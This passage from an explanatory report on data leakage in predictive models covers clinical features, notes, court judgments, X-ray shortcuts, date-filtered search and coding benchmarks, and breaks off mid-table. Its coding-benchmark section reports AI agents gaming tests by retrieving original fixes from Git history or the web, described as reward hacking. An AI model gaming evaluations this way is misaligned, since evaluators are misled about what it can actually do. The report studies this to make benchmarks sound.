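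They also describe how a model's reliance on orders could mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules out the condition, but a model that has learned from orders may still rate the patient as high risk. If the doctor trusts the model and orders more tests to find out why, the new orders may raise the score further.

### When an available feature is legitimate

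There is a reasonable case for letting a model use any data that will be available at prediction time. Clinicians notice things that are never entered in the structured record, such as a patient's colour or confusion, and their orders reflect some of what they notice. Removing those orders from the model's inputs can make its predictions less accurate.

The argument against using these features is that a warning is useless to a clinician who already suspects the condition. Smith, in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, quotes Tjandra as saying that testing a model on data from after clinicians suspect sepsis "does not align with what would aid clinicians in practice". Kamran and colleagues add that redundant warnings contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them.

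This objection is convincing for alerts to the treating doctor, but it is too broad as a general rule. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues see a role in staffing and planning for models that learn from clinicians' actions. Yang and colleagues accept such models for ranking patients by risk after investigations have begun. A blood-culture order could therefore be a legitimate or illegitimate feature, depending on how the model is used.

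| Intended use | Is a blood-culture order legitimate? |
|---|---|
| Warn the treating doctor about sepsis that nobody suspects | No, because the order shows that someone already suspects an infection |
| Estimate the risk of death for patients already under investigation | Yes, because the suspicion is part of the starting point |
| Forecast how many intensive care beds a hospital will need tomorrow | Yes, because the planner needs a total and has not examined the patients |
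| Warn doctors at a hospital that orders few cultures | No, and the model may fail there because the order is often missing |

As with the blood-pressure drugs, who receives the prediction matters more here than the date of the order. This is what Davis and colleagues mean by perspective.

Differences between hospitals are another reason for caution. A model that depends on orders works best in hospitals where doctors are quick to suspect the outcome. Yang and colleagues point out that its key features may be missing where resources are limited or the outcome is less readily recognized, which is where clinicians most need help.

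### Why a causal rule is not enough

A causal rule would exclude every feature that is a consequence of the outcome, which might seem to avoid these judgments. Kaufman and colleagues offer a causal reading of leakage that draws on causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from sepsis to an antibiotic order would make the order suspect.

*Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) gives another reason to leave out an outcome's consequences. It argues that a model built on the outcome's direct causes should be more reliable in new settings, because consequences can bring in variables unrelated to the outcome. An antibiotic order, for instance, depends on the hospital's prescribing policy as well as the patient's infection. A model that uses the order may also need information about the policy, and both may change at the next hospital. In practice,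 however, models that use all available features have often predicted at least as well in new settings as models limited to causes.

The rule is too strict a test of legitimacy for diagnostic models. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from its effects, such as coughing, fever and a shadow on a chest X-ray. A model limited to causes would have to rely on features such as age, smoking and exposure to infection. It could estimate who is at risk of pneumonia but would be poor at identifying who has it.

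The rule is also too lenient. It allows a model that predicts death to use a decision to withdraw life support, because that decision is a cause of death. But the decision reveals that doctors already expect the patient to die, so a warning based on it would be pointless. The rule may also allow a model that predicts sepsis to use an antibiotic order from Monday when the diagnosis is recorded on Wednesday. The infection caused both, so the rule excludes the order only if the developer defines the outcome as the infection rather than the recorded diagnosis.

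A causal graph is more useful if it includes the people who will act on the prediction. Infection may cause a fever, which makes a doctor suspicious, and the doctor then orders a culture. An alert to that doctor can legitimately use the fever but not the order, because the order comes after the doctor already suspects an infection. A forecast of how many beds will be needed tomorrow can use both. The graph should also include the decision to measure, since the fever may be on record only because a worried nurse took an extra temperature reading.

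## Check text, images and retrieved documents for the outcome

Someone who reviews only the list of features will have no reason to object to "progress notes" or "chest X-ray", but either can give away the outcome. An antibiotic order is easier to check because it has its own column, so a reviewer can ask who placed it, when and why. A clinical note is also a single item on the list, but it may contain thousands of words, and a few of them can reveal the outcome. The web pages and code repositories that a language model opens while it works have the same problem.

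### Discharge plans in clinical notes

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) used notes to predict which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 operations at one medical centre, and patients went home the next day after 438 of them (22%).

They first filtered the notes by date, keeping only those from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day. Such notes often contain phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow" or the abbreviation "dc". The surgeon wrote the plan before the patient left, so the note satisfies the availability rule but still gives away the likely outcome.

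Deleting telltale words from the text removes only the ones someone thought to list. In a companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), the same team masked words such as "discharge" and phrases such as "within 24 hours" before training some of their models. That would not catch a note that the patient's daughter will collect her at ten, which also suggests that she is about to go home.

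Cho and colleagues therefore used a model to help find the cues. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, on the date-filtered notes with every word left in. They calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. In the training notes, they masked the words that had the largest average contributions and were also on a list of discharge terms, then trained the same model again.

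| | Original notes | Masked training notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Predicting 22% for everyone would score about 0.17. The retrained model ranked patients slightly less well and found fewer of those who went home, but its probabilities were more accurate. Cho and colleagues also report better calibration, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to the actual discharge rates.

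The drop of 0.03 in AUROC probably understates how much the notes revealed about the outcome. In the example "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", Cho and colleagues masked only "tomorrow", and the remaining words still suggest an early discharge. Their method also can't remove a cue that is missing from the list of discharge terms, however much the model relies on it. Developers would learn more by reading all the most influential words before comparing them with any list. Cho and colleagues also didn't test masking random words for comparison, so the better probabilities may not be due to removing these particular cues.

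The date filter may itself have leaked the outcome. For patients who stayed longer, both papers describe excluding only the notes from the day before discharge onwards. The data could therefore include a note from the third day for a patient who left on the fifth, which shows that she did not go home on the first. The effect may have been small, because the model read a limited amount of text and the team also describes its inputs as notes from the day of surgery. Using the same cutoff for every patient would remove the doubt.

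The companion paper also reports models that combined notes with other data. After masking, three of the four models predicted that nobody would go home the next day, while their Brier scores fell from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.03. These scores can't be compared fairly, because a rarer outcome lowers the Brier score by itself. The published results imply that about 22% of patients went home the next day in the first test but only about 4% in the second.

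Cho and colleagues accept that some planning language may be legitimate. Whether it is depends on who receives the prediction, as with the blood-culture orders. The notes may not have been needed, since a model without them had an AUROC of 0.95. That model relied mainly on procedure codes and demographics, so developers would have to check when the codes became available.

### Facts taken from finished judgments

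*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Twelve used appropriate data, and three used private data, so nobody could tell whether it was appropriate. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of leakage findings counts the other 156 as affected, the most of any entry on the list.

Most of these systems predict a court's verdict from the "facts" section of the same published judgment. Developers test them on judgments held out from training, and many report scores above 90%. But the court writes that section when it gives its decision. By then it has heard the witnesses, chosen between conflicting accounts and left out whatever it considers irrelevant to the law it is applying. Like a hospital's final diagnosis codes, the text isn't available when the prediction is needed, and the decision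 has also shaped its contents.

A high score therefore shows only that the verdict can be inferred from the court's own account of the case. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing doesn't have that account, so the score doesn't show that the verdict could have been predicted then.

Medvedeva and McBride cite an experiment with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts that the court had published before its decision. Some of this gap may reflect legitimate information that emerged during the proceedings, but 0.64 is the better guide to how well the model could forecast a decision.

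The review identifies several kinds of document that exist before the decision. The results below come from different courts and use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the documents.

| Source | Reported result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The European court's summary of a case it has accepted | 75% accuracy, later 65–68% | Arrives too late for someone deciding whether to apply |
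| A lower court's decision, used to predict an appeal | F1 score of 0.57 | Covers only cases that someone appealed |
| The plaintiff's claims or complaint | 67% and 61% accuracy | Gives one side's version |
| Expert-coded details of US Supreme Court cases | 70% accuracy | Few other courts have such data |

Developers can still train on finished judgments if they test on documents that users would have before the decision. They also need to check information extracted from judgments. For example, "value of the claim" could mean the sum the plaintiff originally requested or the sum established during the case. Medvedeva and McBride consider it most reliable to collect documents from pending cases, make predictions and wait for the courts to decide.

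Researchers who work on court decisions, like those who work on chronic kidney disease, often say "prediction" when they mean classification. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) proposes separate terms for identifying a verdict in a text, categorising judgments by outcome and forecasting future decisions.

### Treatment and ink in images

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

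The radiologist then checked the test set and found drains in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. If all three figures were calculated with the same X-rays without a collapsed lung, the overall AUROC should be about 0.91, so the comparison may not be exact. The difference is still large, and the model did worse on the patients who most needed it, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal and patients with a drain are already being treated.

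The drain is already in the image when someone takes the X-ray, so it passes the availability rule. Finding it required looking at the images, or at least at the model's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping the collapsed-lung images automatically by how the model represented them. A drain was present in 17% of the images in the high-error group, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method did not separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays, so it is a first check that takes little effort but does not replace a radiologist.

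Later studies confirmed the effect. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports AUROCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a difference in accuracy between men and women was no longer significant once both groups had equal shares of drains. Researchers still use the problem to test fixes. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) required training a separate model to label drains because one of the datasets did not record them.

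Ink on the skin can cause a similar problem if doctors mark mainly the moles that worry them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined whether violet surgical ink affected a neural network for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. The network already had European approval as a medical device. Developers can check for this by photographing the same moles before and after marking them and comparing the model's scores.

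### Search results from after the event

Testing a forecasting system on future events can take months, so developers often ask a language model about past events and let it search only for web pages from before a cutoff date. This is called backtesting, and it works only if the date filter keeps out later information.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with each question's opening date as the cutoff. A language model read the 38,879 retrieved pages and rated how much information from after the cutoff each one revealed. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 134 sample documents, and most disagreements were small.

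A third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had a major clue, and for 41% at least one gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, those percentages rose to 81% and 55%.

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff but listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea had a newer list of related stories, which answered the question by linking to news of a missile launch in December 2023. The displayed date could also be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission could also reveal the outcome, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war.

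El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. A language model that saw only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. When it saw the pages with major clues instead, it scored 0.108. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with a known leak and showed the model the leaking pages without the clean ones.

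Search results can still reflect the outcome after pages with later information are removed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that search engines use later information to rank old pages. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, pages about US politics ranked highly, although the date became famous only with the events of 2021. Deleting an updated page can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is, because the original version may have pointed to the wrong answer.

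The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a developer includes the question in a backtest in 2025. A forecaster that knows the test date can work out that the answer is no, because the question has already been settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that would have been settled by the test date whatever the answer.

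One of the two main remedies developers have tried for web pages that leak the outcome is to filter live search. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) restricts search results by date, has a language model check each page's content, limits other tools to data up to the cutoff date and blocks the websites used to settle the forecasting questions. These filters should catch many leaks, but the language model can make mistakes.

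The safer remedy is to search stored copies, which are the web's equivalent of as-of data. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of Reddit and let models read only posts from before the prediction date. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used 17.4 million news articles and dated each one by when a web crawler had saved it, rather than by the publisher's own date, which could be as late as 2029. In a check of 10,000 retrieved articles, none had a crawl date after the cutoff. A modern ranking system can still move a stored page up the search results, so Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word counts or with an older model, though the results may be worse.

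### Later fixes in code repositories

Many tests of coding agents use real bugs that developers have already fixed. The agent receives a copy of the project from before the fix and tries to fix the bug itself. Projects usually keep their history in Git, a system that stores each set of changes as a commit. If the copy still includes later commits, the agent can look up the original fix.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found this problem in the public version of SWE-Bench-Pro, which has 731 tasks. They removed the later commits, left the working files and earlier history unchanged, and reran the models without internet access.

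| Model | Solved with later commits | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% |

Most of the other models' scores changed by about a point or less. The leak helped only agents that read the history, so it affected comparisons between models as well as their scores. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history, it solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.7% after the clean-up.

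They also searched the records of successful runs for commands that displayed the exact fix, and found them in 4.7% of all tasks for Opus 4.6 and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. These figures omit cases where an agent found the same change in another commit. They also include tasks that an agent might have solved anyway, which may be why GPT-5.4's score fell by less than 5.3 points.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same leak in another test, SWE-bench-Multilingual, through manual inspection. The software that prepared the tasks had removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After a full clean-up, none of the eight retested models scored higher, and Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8 points.

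*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history for a bug's issue number, found the fix and copied it almost line for line. Such an agent is not necessarily trying to cheat, because a human developer might well make the same search. But when the bug was new, the history contained no fix. The benchmark normally gives agents a repository with only one commit. This prevents the leak but also removes older commits that a developer could legitimately have consulted, so the clean-up by Gupta and colleagues is closer to the real task.

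Removing later commits is not enough if the agent can use the internet. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. According to a model's review of 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, the agent took the fix from the web in 57% of runs and from Git history in 9%. With the history removed and internet access restricted, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop could come from losing access to legitimate online documentation.

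Jain also reports that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, although Gupta and colleagues found that it lost nearly seven when they removed only the later commits. The two teams used different instructions and tools, and Jain notes that instructions affect how often agents look for the fix. A single figure for the leak's effect on a model is therefore unreliable. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from their task images, but Cursor's copies were older.

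Installed software can also be newer than the bug. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the installed version already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem, so it started looking for the solution. Developers should check the dates of installed programs as well as the repository.

### Answers memorised in training

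A language model may have learned the outcome in training, even if the search results and repositories it uses do not contain it. This train-test overlap needs a separate check. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures it by comparing forecasts for events settled before and after the model's training cutoff, accounting for question difficulty.

Asking a model whether it has learned a fact is unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 first answered that it didn't have a past financial figure and then produced the correct value. A model's stated training cutoff date can also be wrong or cover only part of its training. Paleka and colleagues consider the model's release date a safer limit, if nobody has updated the model since. They add that the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot can contain later facts, so developers need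 to check those too.

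## Look for features that predict suspiciously well

A hospital dataset can have thousands of columns, and a developer who has to trace each one to its source needs to know where to start. Statistical screens can help by picking out features that predict the outcome unusually well. Developers should run these screens on the training records so that the held-out test data stays untouched.

### Compare the score with earlier results

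A quick first check is to compare the model's performance with that of earlier models for the same task. The hypertension model scored well above earlier ones, which was a reason to look at its features. A large improvement can also have a legitimate cause, such as a population in which cases are easy to tell apart. If the score is similar to earlier ones, the model may still have a leak, because the earlier models may have had the same one.

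Illegitimate features seem to explain the accuracy of models that use an annual telephone survey of American adults to identify people who have had a heart attack. Dozens of studies report an AUROC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model on 442,067 people's answers and also got about 0.89 with every one. The 39 features included whether a person had previously been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had had a chest CT scan. The researchers regard both as consequences of the diagnosis that the models were supposed to predict.

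### Score each feature alone

The next screen is to train a small model on one feature at a time and rank the features by AUROC. Suppose a hospital wants to predict at admission which patients will die during their stay. In its completed records, 2,000 of 100,000 patients died. Staff opened an end-of-life checklist for 90% of those who died and 1% of the survivors. They recorded an organ-donation assessment for only 3% of those who died and for almost no survivors. Both entries come long after admission, so both features are illegitimate.

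The third feature in the table is legitimate. An airline wants to predict, an hour before departure, which flights will leave more than 30 minutes late. At that point it knows whether the incoming aircraft is running that late, and it can still bring in a spare.

| | End-of-life checklist | Organ-donation assessment | Late incoming aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the feature | 1,800 of 2,000 | 60 of 2,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
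| Non-cases with the feature | 980 of 98,000 | 3 of 98,000 | 180 of 9,000 |
| Frequency of the outcome | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.515 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 65% | 95% | 83% |
| Legitimate? | No | No | Yes |

The checklist stands out, but the organ-donation assessment looks useless by AUROC, even though 60 of the 63 patients who had one died. A yes-or-no feature found in a share *p* of cases can't have an AUROC above (1 + *p*)/2. If *p* is 3%, the limit is 0.515, even if everyone who has the feature is a case. A model that combines it with dozens of other rare codes can still reach a high AUROC.

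Developers should therefore check precision as well. For each code or category, they can calculate the proportion of people with it who are cases and compare that with the overall frequency of the outcome. They should ignore codes that very few people have, because these can have high precision by chance. If 10,000 codes each belong to two patients and 2% of patients die, about four codes will have a precision of 100% by chance (10,000 × 0.02²). With five patients per code, this would almost never happen.

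Both measures would also rank the late aircraft near the top, so an analyst who deleted every feature above some threshold would lose the airline's best predictor.

Scoring features one at a time also misses leaks that come from combining features. A patient's date of birth and age at last contact may each predict death only moderately well. Together they give the approximate date of last contact, which can reveal who stopped appearing in the records.

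### A perfect model of student dropout

Paz (2025), in *When Administrative Networks Fail*, tried to predict which civil engineering students at an Argentine university would drop out, using records from their first three semesters. The study covered 1,343 students in 15 yearly cohorts, and Paz tested each model on cohorts excluded from its training data. An early version had an F1 score and an AUROC of 1.00 in every test. Paz considered this virtually impossible with educational data and looked for features with an unusually strong link to the outcome.

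Two administrative variables contained information from after the three semesters. *Cursando* showed whether the student was still enrolled. None of the enrolled students counted as dropouts, compared with 89.3% of the others. *Egreso* showed whether the student had graduated. Paz defined a dropout as someone who had left without graduating, so the two variables together reproduced the outcome exactly.

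Neither variable alone would have predicted dropout perfectly. If about 57% of the students dropped out, as in Paz's other study of 1,343 engineering students, the enrolment variable would have an AUROC of about 0.92. The graduation variable would have an AUROC of only about 0.58 because few students had graduated, even though no graduate was a dropout. CAPIRE, Paz's framework for excluding data from after the observation time, did not exclude either variable, so someone still has to check each field against the declared cutoff.

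Removing the two variables lowered the AUROC to 0.978 and the F1 score to 0.941. Paz describes these results as realistic and free of leakage, but the corrected model's feature importances, which estimate how much it relies on each feature, give some reason for doubt. The most important feature was the date of the student's last activity (0.207), followed by the date of the last re-enrolment (0.070). If these dates come from the full record, they largely reveal who left and when.

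Paz states that no feature uses data from after the third semester. Paz names early grades and progress through the curriculum as the main predictors, but does not discuss the two dates. The importance score usually reported for random forests favours features with many distinct values, such as dates. This bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because date of birth scored only 0.042. Even a last-activity date that stops at the cutoff could identify students who had already left. Checking how the university produces this field would show whether it includes activity after the cutoff, and refitting the model without the two dates would show how much they matter.

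An importance ranking can find features that a single-feature score misses, because it reflects how the model uses features together. The ranking for the hypertension model showed that it relied on blood-pressure drugs. But if several features leak the same information, the importance may be split among them, and each can rank low. Rare codes may also rank low because they affect few predictions. Someone who read only the top ten features would have missed the code for a scratched cornea in one of the models that predicted death from diagnosis codes.

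### Refit the model without the suspects

An ablation refit retrains the model without a group of suspect features to measure how much its score depends on them. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the heart-disease diagnosis and the CT scan from the survey data, the AUROC of each of their ten models fell by about 0.05, to about 0.84. The AUPRC fell by more than a third, from about 0.42 to 0.26. Developers should therefore compare both measures, as the synthetic hospital data in *LeakBench* also suggested.

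The similar drop in all ten models is good evidence that the two features, not a better algorithm, raised the score to 0.89. It is weaker evidence that the whole difference is leakage, because some people learn that they have coronary heart disease years before a heart attack. The survey asks only whether each event ever happened, so its data can't separate people who were diagnosed before their heart attack from those diagnosed afterwards. The outcome was also a past heart attack, so even the reduced models identify people who have already had one.

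The scores also don't show when to stop removing features, because removing a useful feature usually lowers the score whether or not the feature is legitimate. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' study, leaving out previous strokes lowered the AUROC by another 0.008, and using only 15 facts that people can report without a clinician's involvement brought it down to about 0.82. The researchers were right to sort the features by risk of leakage before training any model, because the scores could not then influence their judgment.

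Removing suspicious features one at a time can hide a leak. Suppose a dataset contains both a date of death and a discharge destination of "mortuary". Removing either one barely changes the model's accuracy, because the model can use the other. Developers should remove all features from the same source together, such as everything from the billing system, and then add them back in smaller groups to see which ones affect accuracy.

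### Check accuracy over time and missing values

If a model runs repeatedly, its developers can compare its performance at different times before the outcome. Suppose a model that predicts death has an AUROC of 0.70 two days ahead, 0.73 one day ahead and 0.96 in the last six hours. Some rise is normal because patients get worse, but a jump this large suggests that something new enters the record shortly before death, such as an order to stop active treatment.

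An AUROC that hardly changes with how far ahead the model predicts can also be suspicious. If a developer has attached the final diagnosis codes to every hour of the stay, the model may predict death ten days ahead as accurately as one hour ahead. A stable risk factor such as age could produce a similar pattern, though usually with a lower AUROC. This check requires a reliable date for the outcome itself, not just for the diagnosis code.

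Another useful screen is to replace each of a feature's values with a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it is missing, then measure how well that predicts the outcome. DataRobot's *Data quality checks*, part of the documentation for a commercial modelling tool, gives the example of a "churn reason" field used to predict which customers will leave. The company fills in a reason only after a customer has left, so any entry gives away the outcome.

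Checking only a feature's values can miss a leak in whether the value was recorded. Suppose a hospital measures lactate in 70% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, and the results are similar in both groups. If the software replaces missing results with the median, lactate will look uninformative. But whether a patient has a result at all predicts sepsis with an AUROC of (1 + 0.70 − 0.10)/2 = 0.80, because doctors order the test when they are worried.

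The screen can also expose a difference in data collection, for instance if researchers took cases from a carefully completed disease registry and non-cases from ordinary records. But the presence of a test result can also be predictive for a legitimate reason. Having a previous mammogram result on record may predict breast cancer partly because screening programmes invite women in higher-risk age groups.

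### Why shuffling the outcomes does not expose an illegitimate feature

Developers who distrust a high score often run a shuffle test, also called label permutation. They randomly reassign the outcomes among the records, retrain the model and check whether it still beats guessing. This works well for some errors, but it can't expose a feature such as the end-of-life checklist.

In the invented hospital, 2.8% of all patients have a checklist. After shuffling, the 2,000 patients labelled as deaths are a random sample, so about 2.8% of them have a checklist, as do about 2.8% of the others. Shuffling has broken the link between the checklist and death that caused the problem, so the AUROC falls to about 0.5. A developer who expects a sound model to fall to 0.5 will miss the problem.

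*Model validation in machine learning*, the guide for biomedical researchers, recommends that developers test for errors in their data processing by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis. If the score stays clearly above chance, they should recheck feature selection, preprocessing, duplicates and the grouping of records. In one of the guide's constructed examples, the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn, but selecting features using all the records before splitting them gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Selecting the features within each training set lowers it to 51.7%.

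This advice is sound because the shuffled outcomes go through the same faulty process as the real ones. For repeated records, the guide advises shuffling by patient, so that all of one patient's records get the same new label. After this shuffle, a model that recognises patients across the split will still score above chance. The guide also warns that a permutation test can't prove that a model is free of leakage. The guide lists implausibly high performance from one or a few features as the warning sign that they give away the outcome.

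Shuffling the outcomes can expose one kind of illegitimate feature, the kind that the developer's own code calculates from the outcomes. Suppose the code calculates each ward's death rate and includes the patient whose death the model is meant to predict. If the developer shuffles the outcomes before running that code, the new rates will contain the shuffled outcomes, and the model's score may stay above chance. Shuffling won't expose a checklist that was already in the data, because the checklist doesn't change when the outcomes do.

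*PRAISE* (2026), a workflow to help scientists who don't program use published AI models, recommends the shuffle test when scores are higher than expected. The result could be falsely reassuring, because an illegitimate feature is one of the more likely causes of such scores. The four-point leakage protocol in *PRAISE* covers how to split the data and use each part, but not whether the features are legitimate. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) is more careful. In its tests on recordings of brain activity, scores between 0.69 and 0.86 fell to about 0.5 after shuffling, but it concludes only that the models depended on the labels, not that they were free of every kind of leakage.

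A faster version of the test keeps the trained model's predictions and compares them with shuffled outcomes. Korkmaz (2026) tried this on simulated data with *bioLeak*, a software package for auditing biomedical models. When models had some real signal and no leakage, their predictions matched the true outcomes significantly better than the shuffled ones in 84.2% of runs. A good model should do this, so a significant result shows that the model predicts something but not whether it does so legitimately.

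### What automatic detectors do

Several commercial tools check for leakage automatically. DataRobot defines target leakage as a feature whose value can't be known at prediction time, but its detector measures how well each feature alone predicts the outcome, using a normalised Gini score (2 × AUROC − 1 for a yes-or-no outcome). The other tools work similarly. *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI* describes a tool that trains a model on all features, then tests the important ones separately. One Model trains a random forest on each feature, and AWS's *Analyze and Visualize* describes a report that ranks features by AUROC.

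Because of the (1 + *p*)/2 limit, the tools can catch a yes-or-no feature at these thresholds only if it appears in a large enough share of cases.

| Tool | Default response | Smallest share of cases for any response |
|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | Warns above a Gini of 0.85 (AUROC 0.925) and removes above 0.975 (AUROC 0.9875) | 85% |
| Driverless AI | Reports from an AUROC of 0.8 and removes above 0.999 | 60% |
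| One Model | Removes at an AUROC of 0.85 | 70% |
| AWS Data Wrangler | Ranks features for the user to review | No threshold |

The first three tools would all miss the organ-donation assessment but respond to the late-aircraft feature, which One Model would delete unless the user changed the setting. The AWS report uses a sample of up to about 1,000 rows. With 63 assessments among 100,000 patients, more than half of such samples would contain none.

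Alteryx's *target_leakage_data_check* flags features that have a correlation of at least 0.95 with the outcome, or a similarly strong result on other measures. Even the end-of-life checklist has a correlation of only about 0.76 with death, because many patients with a checklist survive. The 0.95 threshold is suitable for finding near-copies of the outcome but few other illegitimate features.

The result can also depend on how the software stores a feature. In DataRobot's *Features and data*, staff discuss a student's feature, a vehicle or equipment model ID, that triggered a warning only after the student converted it from a number to a category. The converted feature had a Gini score of 0.8501, just above the threshold of 0.85. The conversion didn't change where the IDs came from or when they were available, so the warning didn't show whether they were legitimate.

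Some tools inspect a developer's code instead of the data. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a code editor extension that reports train-test overlap, preprocessing errors and repeated use of the test set. The extension doesn't report illegitimate features, which look like any other column in the code.

The commercial detectors seem to have no published independent tests. The closest evidence comes from tests of the single-feature scan in Korkmaz's own package, which uses a threshold equivalent to an AUROC of 0.95. In simulations with no real signal, the scan caught a planted noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 runs but never caught the other three planted leaks. It raised no false alarms on clean data. One of the missed leaks, a measurement from the future, carried no information about the outcome in that test, so a fairer count is one leak caught out of three.

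Korkmaz also planted three leaking features in real data on 2,015 ovarian tumour samples, used to predict survival after three years. The planted features raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81. The strongest was again a noisy copy of the outcome, with more noise than before. It scored 0.54 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect predictor scores 1, so it fell below the automatic threshold of 0.9 and was not flagged. But the best gene in the clean analysis scored only 0.17, so a person reading the ranked list would have had good reason to investigate the planted feature.

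A second scan, which combined many features, did distinguish the leaking data from the clean data. But in the simulations it also flagged clean data whenever that data contained real signal. Korkmaz therefore recommends interpreting the scans together and with knowledge of the data.

### Whether statistics can identify leakage

In their letter about the hypertension model, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues wrote that no statistical method can point out leakage. They are right if they mean that statistics alone can't settle whether a feature is legitimate. Suppose the airline's database also has a delay code that staff enter after take-off, and that it is present for exactly the same flights as the late-aircraft flag. The code and the flag will have the same statistical relationship to the outcome, so a method that uses only those columns must accept both or reject both, even though only the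 flag is legitimate. To reject just the code, someone has to know when staff enter it.

The claim is too strong if "pointing out" includes flagging a suspect. Paz found the enrolment and graduation variables through their statistical links to the outcome, then used knowledge of what they recorded to reject them. The letter itself reports a large drop in AUROC after removing mechanical ventilation, which would have been a good reason to investigate that feature. DataRobot, which sells a detector, similarly says in *Target Leakage* that there is "no way to identify target leakage with 100% accuracy" and that users need substantial knowledge of the subject.

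If the data include a history of changes, a developer can test availability directly by comparing each final value with the one visible at prediction time and counting how many differ. This test would identify the airline's delay code, which would be missing from every record an hour before departure, but not lisinopril in the hypertension model, which was on record in time. A low position in any of these rankings also doesn't show that a feature is legitimate.

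## Automated modelling agents that select leaking features

Automated modelling software ranks features much as a statistical screen does, but it keeps the highest-ranked ones instead of leaving a person to question them.

Forward selection is one of the simplest methods of this kind. It starts with no features and adds one at a time. Let *S* be the set chosen so far and *V* the score on validation records, which developers keep back for comparing models. The next feature is the *j* that maximises

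*V*(*S* ∪ {*j*}).

This expression does not include the availability time *a*(*j*). The validation records come from the same completed data as the training records, so a leaking feature raises *V* as a legitimate one does, and often by more. A person might overlook one such column among thousands, but software that tries every column will probably find it.

### Three collections of hospital records

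Bao and colleagues used LeakBench, their set of audits, to measure how often automated modelling agents select leaking features. Every task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

| Data | Prediction time | Counted as available | Counted as leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
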